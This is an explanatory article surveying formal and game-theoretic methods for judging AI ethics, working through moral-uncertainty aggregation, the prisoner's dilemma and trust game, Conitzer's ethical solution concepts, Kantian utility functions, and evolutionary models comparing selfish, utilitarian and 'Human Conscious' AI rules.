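# Formal and game-theoretic frameworks for evaluating the ethics of AI systems

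## What a formal evaluation of an AI system's ethics contains

A formal framework for AI ethics is a stated procedure for judging what an AI system does or should do. It takes moral judgments, ethical theories or rules as input, combines them step by step, and returns, for example, a verdict, a ranking, a score or a proof. The work belongs mostly to machine ethics, which studies how machines behave toward people and each other. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) sorts the formal branch of this field by method. Some researchers use logic, some use reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and others use game theory and the mathematics of voting.

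All of them face the difficulty that people disagree about morality and ethical theories conflict. An evaluation that only reports the disagreement is of little use to an engineer whose machine has to do one thing or the other.

### A robot and two doors

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a case small enough to work through by hand in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway in a burning residential building. Human firefighters will need about five minutes to clear the rubble and follow. The door on the right is open, and a person lies collapsed in the burning room behind it. That room will burn out before the firefighters arrive unless the robot controls the flames with its extinguisher. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a probability of one half that they are still inside. It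 could break that door down just in time for the firefighters to arrive. It has time for only one room.

Someone who counts expected lives will send the robot left, since half of four is two and the right-hand room holds one person. Szabo and colleagues attribute this reasoning to a version of utilitarianism. They attribute to a version of deontology the view that the robot has an absolute duty to a person in immediate danger of dying and so should go right.

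The two theories disagree only about how much weight to give a possible victim. In the version of the duty used here, two people in immediate danger take priority over one. If the robot could see four people in danger on the left, it should go left under both theories.

### Three ethical theories

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. In utilitarianism, this depends on their effects on well-being. The classic form, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, for everyone taken together, than any alternative, where pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. The entry splits this into eleven claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. One is that only an act's actual consequences matter, regardless of what the agent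 could have foreseen. Suppose the robot breaks down the left door and finds an empty room. On the classic theory it acted wrongly, because it could have saved someone who died, but on a version that uses expected consequences it acted rightly. A framework that takes utilitarianism as an input therefore has to specify which version it uses.

Deontology judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms forbid some choices however good the results. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs. If the killing has no other morally important effects, consequentialist reasoning requires it, while these deontologists forbid it. Yet many of them allow a bystander to turn a runaway trolley away from five trapped workers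 and toward one. The number of deaths can therefore matter to a deontologist, but so does the way a death comes about.

In one prominent version of deontology, the strictest duties are negative, such as the duty not to kill, and the robot kills nobody whichever door it chooses. Szabo and colleagues instead use an absolute duty to rescue, which they acknowledge is one of many deontological principles. Another principle might permit both choices.

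Virtue ethics starts from character. When someone needs help, a utilitarian points to the good that helping would do, a deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others", and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that makes this comparison, describes a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways for certain reasons. A trader who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught does not have the virtue of honesty. The entry therefore calls it reckless to attribute a virtue based on one act, or even a series of similar acts. This is a problem for any test that records only what an AI system does.

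It is also easily lost when ethical theory is put into technical terms. In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of technical work, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) write that agents with virtue ethics should have an inner drive to be "perceived favourably by others", which is uncomfortably close to the trader's motive.

### Four parts of a framework

Every formal framework has an input, a representation of the situation, a rule for combining the inputs, and an output. Szabo and colleagues take as input a set of ethical theories, each with a credence, which is a weight between 0 and 1 that they interpret as the degree to which a society accepts the theory. The credences add up to 1. Each theory also gives every available action a choiceworthiness value, a number for how strongly it favours that action. The representation is a list of actions, here the two doors. The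 rule combines the credences and choiceworthiness values into the output, a ranking of the doors. Szabo and colleagues leave open how to obtain the choiceworthiness values, which is a large gap because the ranking depends on them.

GenEth, a tool that Anderson and Anderson published in 2014, starts from judgments about cases instead of whole theories. As Yu and colleagues describe it, ethicists discuss a dilemma and record its morally relevant features, such as harm or benefit, as integers. A duty is a responsibility to make a feature as large or as small as possible. Each action becomes a row of integers showing how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and each case compares two actions. A program then searches for a general principle that fits the ethicists' judgments, and engineers can try that principle on new cases.

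A rule for combining inputs cannot correct a bad input. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an example that Abel and colleagues analysed in 2016. A simulated agent is uncertain whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can do either at once or first ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns 1 if baking is the ethical act, and killing earns 3 if killing is. If the two possibilities are equally likely, and neither a wrong guess nor the question itself earns anything, baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, killing at once has 1.5, and asking first has 2. Abel and colleagues concluded that the agent can identify the sensible policy, which is to ask. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that the same numbers make killing three people the morally best act in one of the two situations. The arithmetic is correct,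 but the reward specified beforehand is flawed.

A formal evaluation can output a verdict that an act is right or wrong, or a score for how good or bad it is. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that good and bad come in degrees and leave room for a neutral middle, whereas right and wrong do not come in degrees. Converting a score into a verdict therefore requires a further rule, such as that only the highest-scoring act is right, and that rule is itself a moral claim.

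A single total also hides the reasons behind it. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child does the right thing, but the promise still matters, which is why an apology seems appropriate afterwards. Other frameworks return an equilibrium, which describes stable choices among several agents, or a proof that a system obeys a stated rule in every situation its model covers.

### Scales and the weak Pareto principle

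Whether a framework may add its numbers together depends on what they measure. An ordinal scale records only order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three actions carry the same information as 1, 2 and 100. A cardinal scale also records the relative sizes of the gaps. In the second set, the gap between the best action and the middle one is 98 times the gap between the middle one and the worst. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, which covers how groups make collective decisions, gives the exact condition: replacing every score W with aW + b, where a is positive, leaves the cardinal information unchanged.

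That condition allows a different a and b for each theory, but adding scores across theories makes sense only if the theories share a unit. Multiplying all of deontology's scores for the two doors by a thousand, while leaving utilitarianism's alone, would preserve the information in each theory but might change which door has the higher total.

Utilitarians face the same problem within their own theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones wants something done and Smith does not. We can learn what Jones prefers by asking what Jones would choose, but we can't learn this way whether Jones's preference is stronger than Smith's, and philosophers still disagree about what would tell us.

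Suppose a framework ignores strengths and lets each theory vote for one of two doors. There are still many possible rules for combining the votes. Two theories can produce four patterns of votes, and a rule can assign left, right or a tie to each pattern, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. With three theories there are 6,561. Researchers therefore narrow the choice by stating conditions that an acceptable rule must meet.

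One of the mildest is the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option strictly above another whenever every theory or person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists it among the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on methods of aggregation. For two theories and two doors, it fixes the ranking in the two patterns where the theories agree, which cuts the 81 rules to nine. It doesn't settle the robot's case, because the robot's theories disagree. The nine remaining rules include "always follow utilitarianism", "always follow deontology" and "call every disagreement a tie".

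Even this mild condition has critics. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting because each overrates his own chances of winning. Their beliefs cannot both be true, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats their agreement as a poor guide to what is better for them as a pair. The entry adds that the principle is more plausible when there is no uncertainty, but a machine in a smoky hallway is rarely in that situation.

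The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between the weak Pareto principle and individual rights. In his example, Prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each man has the final say over his own reading, then "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the weak Pareto principle ranks it higher, which makes the ranking circular and leaves no best option. Some theorists answer that Sen's condition is a poor formal account of a right. Unless they are correct, a framework that protects private choices and respects every unanimous preference will fail to find a best option for some inputs.

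### Games and equilibria

When the result depends on what several agents do, researchers often represent the situation as a game, which consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that may stand for money, years of freedom, or anything else the player cares about, including other people's welfare.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell in the table gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

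| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets more by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

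The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, any four numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma. Their sizes begin to matter once players can coordinate. With the payoffs above, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5, which is worse than steady cooperation. If the 5 were raised to 100, they would average 50, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best the pair could do.

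An evaluator who reports an equilibrium still has to explain its relevance to ethics, because finding an equilibrium does not show whether the outcome is morally good. Both players here strictly prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, so any ranking that satisfies the weak Pareto principle places the equilibrium lower. An equilibrium also does not always predict how people will play. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, for whom this kind of equilibrium is named, replied that behaviour in a long series of rounds does not show that defecting in a single round is irrational.

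### What is under evaluation

"Is this AI system ethical?" can be a question about a decision procedure, the behaviour of a deployed system, or the organisation that built it. The robot's decision procedure is the rule that turns theories and credences into a ranking of doors. A mathematician can study this rule and may prove, for instance, that it satisfies the weak Pareto principle. The robot's behaviour in a real hallway depends on more than the rule. An outdated list of residents, or a camera that misses the person on the floor, can send it through the wrong door even if the rule is flawless. Evaluating the organisation requires interviews and records rather than theorems, to find out whether it tested the robot in smoke or let anyone outside the company question the choice of credences.

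Auditors already draw part of this distinction. Ji and colleagues describe a scheme by Mökander and colleagues for outside audits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Governance audits examine the company, model audits examine a trained model before its release, and application audits examine products built on it. The scheme has no separate category for a decision procedure like the kind Szabo and colleagues write down, and a trained language model may not contain one that anyone can read.

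Even within a single system, an evaluator has to choose what to evaluate. Knoks and Slavkovik note that in reinforcement learning the word "moral" could describe one action in one situation or a whole policy, which is the system's plan for how to act in every situation. An action that scores badly by itself may belong to the best policy overall. An evaluator who sees the robot leave the collapsed person behind would need to know what the robot does in many other situations before judging its policy.

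## Moral dilemmas represented as games

A better algorithm for planning under uncertainty can help both a warehouse robot and a card-playing program, but no comparably general method exists for moral decisions. Without one, the designers of a self-driving car and of a kidney exchange, where software already determines which patients receive which kidneys, would each have to write their own moral rules. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong et al., 2017) proposes two ways to avoid this. One is to train a classifier on human judgments about many dilemmas. The other is to describe dilemmas as games and extend the methods that game theorists use to solve games.

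Moral dilemmas can be represented as game trees. Each fork is a decision by one player, each branch is an action, and each end point lists a payoff for every player. Unlike a payoff table, such as the one for the prisoner's dilemma, a tree shows who moved first and what the second player knew. The order of moves matters morally because someone who keeps a sum of money may be doing nothing wrong or may be betraying a friend, depending on how they got it.

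### The trust game

Their main example is the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Player 1 has $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, who may return as much of it as he likes. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150. If he returns $75, she ends with $125 and he with $75. Both are better off than if she had kept everything, which would have left her with $100 and him with nothing.

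Conitzer and colleagues keep the game tree small by letting player 1 give only multiples of $50 and player 2 return only multiples of $100.

| Player 1 gives up | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | nothing to return | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
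| $100 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which starts with the last decisions and works back to the first. Suppose each player cares only about their own money. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 can end with $150 or $50, so he returns nothing. If she gives up $100, he keeps all $300. Player 1 can predict this, so she keeps her $100 rather than end with $50 in the first case or nothing in the second. The result is the same if other amounts are allowed, because player 2 never gains by returning money.

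In experiments, people generally give money in both roles. A taste for gambling does not seem to explain why player 1 gives, since many people who trust in this game are unwilling to take the same risk in an equivalent lottery, according to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020). Conitzer and colleagues also doubt that the calculation is too hard for the players, since the game is simple. They think many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that many in player 1's position expect player 2 to feel this way.

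### Why altruism does not capture betrayal

Since a payoff can include other people's welfare, one fix is to raise player 2's payoff whenever player 1 does well. Conitzer and colleagues agree that this can represent altruism but argue that it misses betrayal. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer describes the missing element as a feeling that "you owe me something based on previous actions".

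Suppose player 2 has $150 and player 1 has $50. If player 2 were a pure altruist, he would give player 1 the same amount whether she had trusted him with her money or he had won his in a raffle. Most people would feel a stronger obligation to her if she had trusted them.

Ordinary payoffs could account for betrayal if the modeller knew which end points of the game tree result from one. Only one path leads to each end point, so the modeller could subtract a penalty from player 2's payoff at every end point he reaches through a betrayal. Identifying those end points, however, requires solving at least part of the game. Conitzer and colleagues describe a betrayal as a case in which player 1 knowingly enables player 2 either to benefit them both or to benefit himself even more while significantly hurting her, and he chooses to hurt her. Whether trusting him left her worse off depends on what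 she could have had otherwise, which the modeller can't know without that partial solution. They conclude that the moral assessment has to take place while the game is being solved.

*Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) instead pairs the trust game with a second "social or conscience game", in which the fair choice is to divide the gain equally. If player 1 sends $50, it triples to $150, a gain of $100, so a fair player 2 returns $100 and each player finishes $50 ahead. In the earlier example, he returned $75, half of what he had received. In the paired games, the best amount for player 1 to send depends on her beliefs about player 2. This approach can explain why people trust each other, but the modeller has to supply the standard of fairness.

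### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, derive the moral standard from the game itself. A solution concept is a rule, such as backward induction, for deciding which way of playing counts as the solution. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the 2008 concept, it first solves the game with the players' original preferences, then changes those preferences in light of the solution. For instance, player 2 now wants player 1 to get at least what she could have received in that solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have received in it. The method then solves the game again with the new preferences, and the process repeats.

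A talk by Conitzer and colleagues represents a parking dilemma as a small game. Player 1 is waiting for a parking spot and blocking player 2. If she keeps waiting, she gets a payoff of 3 and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3.

In the first solution, he would steal the spot if she moved aside, because stealing gives him 3 and driving past gives him 1. She therefore keeps waiting, which gives her 3 and him 0. His preferences then change so that he wants her to get at least 3, provided that he gets at least 0. Only driving past meets both conditions. When the players solve the game again, she expects 4 from moving aside and 3 from waiting, so she moves. Both are better off than in the first solution. Another round changes nothing, because driving past still gives her at least 4 and him at least 1.

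The outcome is less clear-cut in the trust game. In the first solution player 1 keeps her $100, so player 2 now prefers that she end with at least $100. He must return at least what she gave up. If she gives up $50, he can return $50 and keep the other $100. But if he returns only the minimum, she ends with exactly $100 whatever she does. The change makes it safe for her to trust him but gives her no reason to, and his own result ranges from nothing to $200 depending on how much she gives.

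Player 1 therefore needs another rule to choose among these equal results. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues that such ties matter because an indifferent player's choice can greatly affect the others, who may then act in ways that greatly affect her. He proposes that players break ties by considering each other's utilities, for example through tit-for-tat. If player 1 simply breaks ties in player 2's favour, she gives up all $100, gets it back, and leaves him with $200.

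The simplified tree gives a different result. Player 2 can return only multiples of $100, so if player 1 gives up $50, he has to return $100 to keep her from losing money. Suppose that he otherwise returns as little as his new preferences allow. In the second solution, she gives up $50 and ends with $150, while he ends with $50. He then wants her to have at least $150, provided that he keeps at least $50. If she gives up $100, he can meet both conditions by returning $200. In the third solution, she therefore gives up all $100 and ends with $200, while he ends with $100. Further rounds change nothing. In both versions, the tripling creates a gain of $200. Player 2 gets all of it when he can return any amount, but the players split it evenly when he can return only multiples of $100. Rounding the amounts to keep the tree small may therefore change what counts as ethical play.

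Letchford and colleagues define their concept only for two-player games of perfect information, in which each player can see the current state of the game, as in chess but not poker. These limits exclude many realistic cases. The firefighting robot in the previous section cannot see whether anyone is behind the closed door, and its choice affects more than two parties. Naumov and Yew cover imperfect information in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, where they construct a formal logic for stating that an agent or group faces a dilemma, meaning that it must consciously choose which of several statements will be true. A designer could use this logic to describe dilemmas but would still need a way to resolve them.

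### What the tree leaves out

A more general solution concept would not help if the game tree omits something morally important. Conitzer and colleagues describe a runaway train that will kill player 2 unless player 1 switches it onto another track, where it will kill player 3. If a death is written as −100, the payoffs for the three players are (0, −100, 0) if player 1 does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if she switches the track. The two branches differ only in who dies. A diagram may label them "do nothing" and "move the train", but these labels are not formally part of the game. Yet many people, including many philosophers, see an important difference between doing harm and allowing it, and hold that switching the track would be wrong.

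Game trees also omit relationships between people. In their talk, Conitzer and colleagues place the captions "save own patient" and "save someone else's patient" under the same tree. A doctor may have a special duty to her own patient, but the payoffs don't show which patient is hers.

One proposal for the train dilemma is to label one action at each decision point as "passive". A rule for solving the game could then treat harm a player causes differently from harm she allows.

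This repair is enough for the train. If the rule counts each death that a player actively causes as w deaths, then with one person on each track, any w greater than 1 favours leaving the train alone. But the label does not distinguish the surgeon from the trolley in the previous section. In both cases passivity leads to five deaths and action to one, so the labelled trees are the same. Many deontologists would forbid the surgeon's killing but allow the bystander to turn the trolley, and no single w gives both results, because the first requires w to be greater than 5 and the second requires it to be at most 5. A second label could record whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect, but the modeller would be adding another contested moral distinction by hand.

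It can also be unclear which action counts as passive. A computer-controlled car has to keep issuing steering commands to stay in its lane, just as it does to swerve. In the firefighting robot's dilemma, choosing either door is an action.

Conitzer and colleagues expect that other extensions will be necessary, such as a record of what each player deserves. A solution concept like that of Letchford and colleagues may already capture what players deserve because of earlier moves in the game, but a player's conviction for a crime years before would have to be added to the representation. Conitzer and colleagues also point out that people judge the same dilemma differently when its wording changes. The game tree leaves out the wording, which is a defect if the aim is to predict human judgments but may be an advantage if the aim is to make coherent ones.

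### Ethical theories as utility functions

A modeller can also leave the game unchanged and write each ethical theory as a utility function, a formula that turns the players' material payoffs into a number for one player to maximise. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section can serve as an example. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

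A simple utilitarian maximises the sum of the payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. The utilitarian therefore cooperates in both cases.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, offer a formula for someone who mixes self-interest with a question associated with Immanuel Kant: what would happen if everyone acted this way? This person, whom they call *homo moralis*, maximises

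(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Here x is the player's own strategy, y is the other player's, and π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The second term, π(x, x), is what the player would get if the other player also played x. The weight of morality, κ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the player is the selfish *homo oeconomicus*, and at 1 the player is *homo kantiensis*, who considers only what would happen if others acted likewise.

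The values for the prisoner's dilemma are as follows.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a cooperator** | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ |
| **Against a defector** | 0(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3κ | 1(1 − κ) + 1κ = 1 |

*Homo moralis* cooperates with a cooperator when 3 > 5 − 4κ, that is, when κ > 1/2. It cooperates with a defector when 3κ > 1, so κ only has to exceed 1/3.

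A player with a κ of 0.4 therefore cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, the reverse of reciprocity. The formula has no term for gratitude or resentment, and its moral term supports cooperation equally in both cases, since universal cooperation yields 3 and universal defection yields 1. However, the selfish gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

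The same gap appears in the trust game. The expression π(x, x) assumes that both players have the same options, but player 1 gives and player 2 returns. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes a language model on such utility functions, deals with this by making each player equally likely to take either role, so that a strategy covers both. Suppose everyone gives up g dollars as player 1 and returns r dollars as player 2. A player's average result is half of (100 − g + r) + (3g − r), which equals 50 + g because r cancels out. *Homo kantiensis* would therefore give up the full $100 as player 1 but have no reason to return any particular amount as player 2. If κ is even slightly below 1, self-interest leads player 2 to keep everything.

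The utilitarian is no more reliable, because the total is $300 however the players divide it. If an extra dollar does more good for the poorer player, both formulas can favour returning some money, but because of player 1's need rather than the trust she placed in player 2. This supports Conitzer and colleagues' claim that other-regarding payoffs alone do not capture betrayal.

Universalising an action also requires deciding how to describe it. The thresholds above assume that a player must either cooperate or defect outright. Suppose that players may also flip a coin, and that the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 100. Two players who both flip coins average (3 + 0 + 100 + 1)/4 = 26 each, while two cooperators get only 3 each. *Homo kantiensis* would then prefer everyone to flip a coin. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) finds further problems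 with Kantian equilibria, a related class of solutions. These equilibria are hard to compute and difficult to extend to games in general, and players can lose a lot when they fail to coordinate.

A moral utility function can improve or worsen the outcome of a game. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, find this for both *homo moralis* and altruists, who care about other people's payoffs. Both motives help in standard public goods games, where people contribute to something that everyone shares, but they can make cooperation harder to sustain in infinitely repeated games.

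An altruist and *homo moralis* can choose differently in coordination games. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If the other player chooses B, an altruist also chooses B, because switching to A would leave both with nothing. For *homo moralis*, A is worth 2κ and B is worth 1, so a player with a κ above 1/2 switches to A. Two such players therefore cannot get stuck at B, but if one of them faces someone who will choose B regardless, switching to A leaves both with nothing.

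Alger and Weibull's earlier paper shows that a mixture of selfishness and this kind of morality is evolutionarily stable when preferences evolve according to material payoffs and individuals cannot observe each other's preferences. This result may help explain why people have such preferences, but it does not show that the preferences are morally correct or which κ an engineer should give a machine.

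### Locating the disagreement

The main objection to using games in ethics is that solving a game shows what follows from each theory but gives no reason to adopt one theory over another. An engineer who is unsure whether to build a utilitarian or a Kantian machine will still be unsure after computing what each would do.

The computation can, however, show how much depends on the choice when only T, the payoff of a lone defector, varies from its original value of 5. Against a defector, a utilitarian and a *homo moralis* with a κ of 0.75 both cooperate for every T that keeps the game a prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, the utilitarian defects once T is above 6, because the two players' total payoff is T if it defects and 6 if it cooperates. *Homo moralis* defects once T is above 9, because it values defecting at 0.25T + 0.75 and cooperating at 3.

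| Payoff of a lone defector | Utilitarian facing a cooperator | *Homo moralis* (κ = 0.75) facing a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Between 3 and 6 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Between 6 and 9 | defects | cooperates |
| Above 9 | defects | defects |

The two theories recommend different actions only in the middle row. A machine's designers can leave the dispute unresolved if T always stays below 6 in its intended use, and if T can reach 8, they know which situation to argue about. This is an advantage over a general debate between utilitarians and Kantians, who may never find out whether they disagree about the case at hand.

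However, the comparison is reliable only if the formulas represent the moral views accurately. Adding the players' payoffs still requires a common unit. *Homo moralis* with a κ below 1 will break a moral rule if the reward is large enough, as the last row shows. Many Kantians would reject that, so they could accept every calculation in the table and still deny that the right-hand column represents their view.

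Where people disagree about morality, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the designers of a moral AI system could adopt the values of a particular person or group, or combine many people's values, for instance by a vote. They do not expect the system to "dictate one true answer". They also suggest using games alongside machine learning. A classifier trained on human judgments could take the result of analyzing a game, "right" or "wrong", as one input among many. What the classifier learns could then reveal moral factors that the game leaves out. Conitzer's later talk *Moral AI* describes a hybrid procedure that starts with people's judgments. Researchers ask the public which features of a situation matter morally, construct scenarios in which those features conflict, and ask which act is wrong. They then correct for bias, ignorance and inconsistency, build a model of each person's judgments,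 and combine the models into one for the group.

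## Population models of how an AI's ethical rule affects society

Designers can write an ethical theory as a utility function and build it into an AI system that acts for its owner, but people still decide whether to use that system or a competitor. If its rule costs them money, they may switch to a system with a different rule, and every switch changes the mix of systems that everyone else deals with.

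Judging an AI's decisions one at a time leaves out how its ethical rule affects society. Researchers study this effect with population models from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread. The modeller specifies the available rules, the payoffs when two individuals meet, and how people choose which system to use. The results describe which rules survive and who gains or loses.

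### A population playing the prisoner's dilemma

A small model can be built from the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier sections, with the same payoffs. In this model, everyone owns an AI system that plays against randomly chosen opponents. A share x of the systems always cooperate, and the rest are selfish and always defect.

A cooperative system earns 3 if it meets another cooperator, which happens with probability x, and otherwise earns nothing, so its average payoff is 3x. A selfish system earns 5 with probability x and 1 with probability 1 − x, so its average payoff is 4x + 1. The selfish system therefore earns x + 1 more on average, whatever the share of cooperators. If owners copy whoever earns more, selfish systems spread until no cooperators remain.

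Each owner gains by switching to a selfish system, but each switch lowers the population's average. When 90% of systems cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 and selfish systems average 4.6. When only 10% cooperate, those averages fall to 0.3 and 1.4. Every system would get 3 if all cooperated, but only 1 if all were selfish.

A regulator could reverse this by charging selfish systems an amount c per encounter. Cooperators then earn more when c exceeds x + 1. Since x cannot exceed 1, a charge above 2 favours cooperation at every x. A charge of 1.5 favours cooperators only while they are in the minority, so the population settles at half cooperators and half selfish systems. With a charge below 1, selfish systems still earn more at every x.

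The regulator must also be able to identify selfish systems. Suppose it can detect only the harm done when a system defects against a cooperator, and it deducts 3 from the defector's payoff each time. Selfish systems then average 2x + (1 − x), or x + 1, and cooperators do better only if they make up more than half the population. Below that point selfishness still spreads, because selfish systems mostly meet each other and so usually avoid the penalty.

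### Selfish, utilitarian and "Human Conscious" AI

*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) presents an early and much fuller model, in which people can also do without AI. Each time two members of the simulated population of 500 meet, the computer draws a new payoff table with four actions for each player. One player's gain is mostly the other's loss, but there is a small surplus on average. People without AI see a distorted version of the table and play an equilibrium of that version. AI systems see the true table and can predict what a person without AI will do.

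Fernandes and colleagues compare four rules for the AI. The first plays an equilibrium of the true payoff table. The selfish rule maximises the owner's payoff, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of both players' payoffs. The fourth, "Human Conscious", seeks gains without harming, on average, people who have no AI. AI systems cannot predict each other, so when two meet, all but the utilitarian kind play an equilibrium.

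People adopt AI systems by imitation. A person's wealth is the total payoff from meeting everyone in the population once. At each step, the simulation picks two people at random, and the first may copy the second's choice of AI system or choice not to use one. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)), where d is how much wealthier the second person is. This probability is 50% when they are equally wealthy, 73% when the second is wealthier by 10, and 99% when the second is wealthier by 50. A person also has a small chance of switching at random. A person can adopt their first AI system only if their wealth is above 37, a quarter of the average in a population without AI.

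When all four kinds of AI compete, 54% of people end up with selfish AI and 46% with none. The adopters' average wealth is 370 and the non-adopters' is −104, because early adopters take so much from the others that the others can no longer afford AI. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth, rises from 0.17 before AI arrived to about 0.88. Average wealth across the whole population rises only from 149 to about 152, so an evaluator who looked only at total wealth would see little change.

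Fernandes and colleagues also ran each rule without competing kinds of AI, which gave the following equilibria.

| Only AI available | Share who adopt it | Wealth of non-adopters | Wealth of adopters | Average wealth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule | 60% | 38 | 229 | 152 | 0.38 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 151 | 0.70 |
| Human Conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 170 | 0.15 |
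| Utilitarian | 0% | 149 | none | 149 | 0.17 |

If everyone had utilitarian AI, average wealth would be 378, slightly more than even the winners get when selfish AI takes over. But nobody adopts it voluntarily, because it will sacrifice its owner's payoff for a larger gain to a stranger, so people do better by letting others own it. Fernandes and colleagues write that a single person without AI could start a chain of imitation that ends with everyone abandoning utilitarian AI.

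Human Conscious AI is the only kind that leaves both adopters and non-adopters better off than in a world without AI. It keeps a running total of what the non-adopters it has met have earned, and another of what it estimates they would have earned against other non-adopters. If the first total is at least as high as the second, it looks for actions that give its owner a positive payoff. Otherwise, it looks for actions that give the other person a positive payoff. Of these actions, it chooses the one with the largest joint payoff, and if there are none, it acts as a utilitarian.

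The running totals protect non-adopters only as a group, because the system can take from one person and make up for it by being generous to another. Selfish AI also outcompetes AI that follows the rule when both are for sale, so Fernandes and colleagues argue that regulation should require AI systems to follow the rule.

These results depend heavily on the price of AI. When adoption is free, selfish AI still wins, but nearly everyone has it, and average wealth is 150 with a Gini coefficient of about 0.14, much as in a world without AI. Even so, equal access may not bring equal benefits. In a separate calculation, Fernandes and colleagues consider two groups whose members cooperate with their own group and defect against the other, but sometimes make mistakes. Everyone receives an AI system that prevents the same fraction of mistakes. If one group makes up 80% of the population and both are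 equally error-prone, each member of the larger group gains nearly twice as much as each member of the smaller one, because members of the larger group more often meet people they mean to cooperate with.

### What later models changed

In the worked example, systems cannot react to an opponent's earlier moves. Suppose instead that each pair plays 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs, and that cooperative systems use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Two such systems each earn 3 per round. A system that always defects earns 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, an average of 1.004. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors as long as cooperators make up at least about one in 2,000 of the population.

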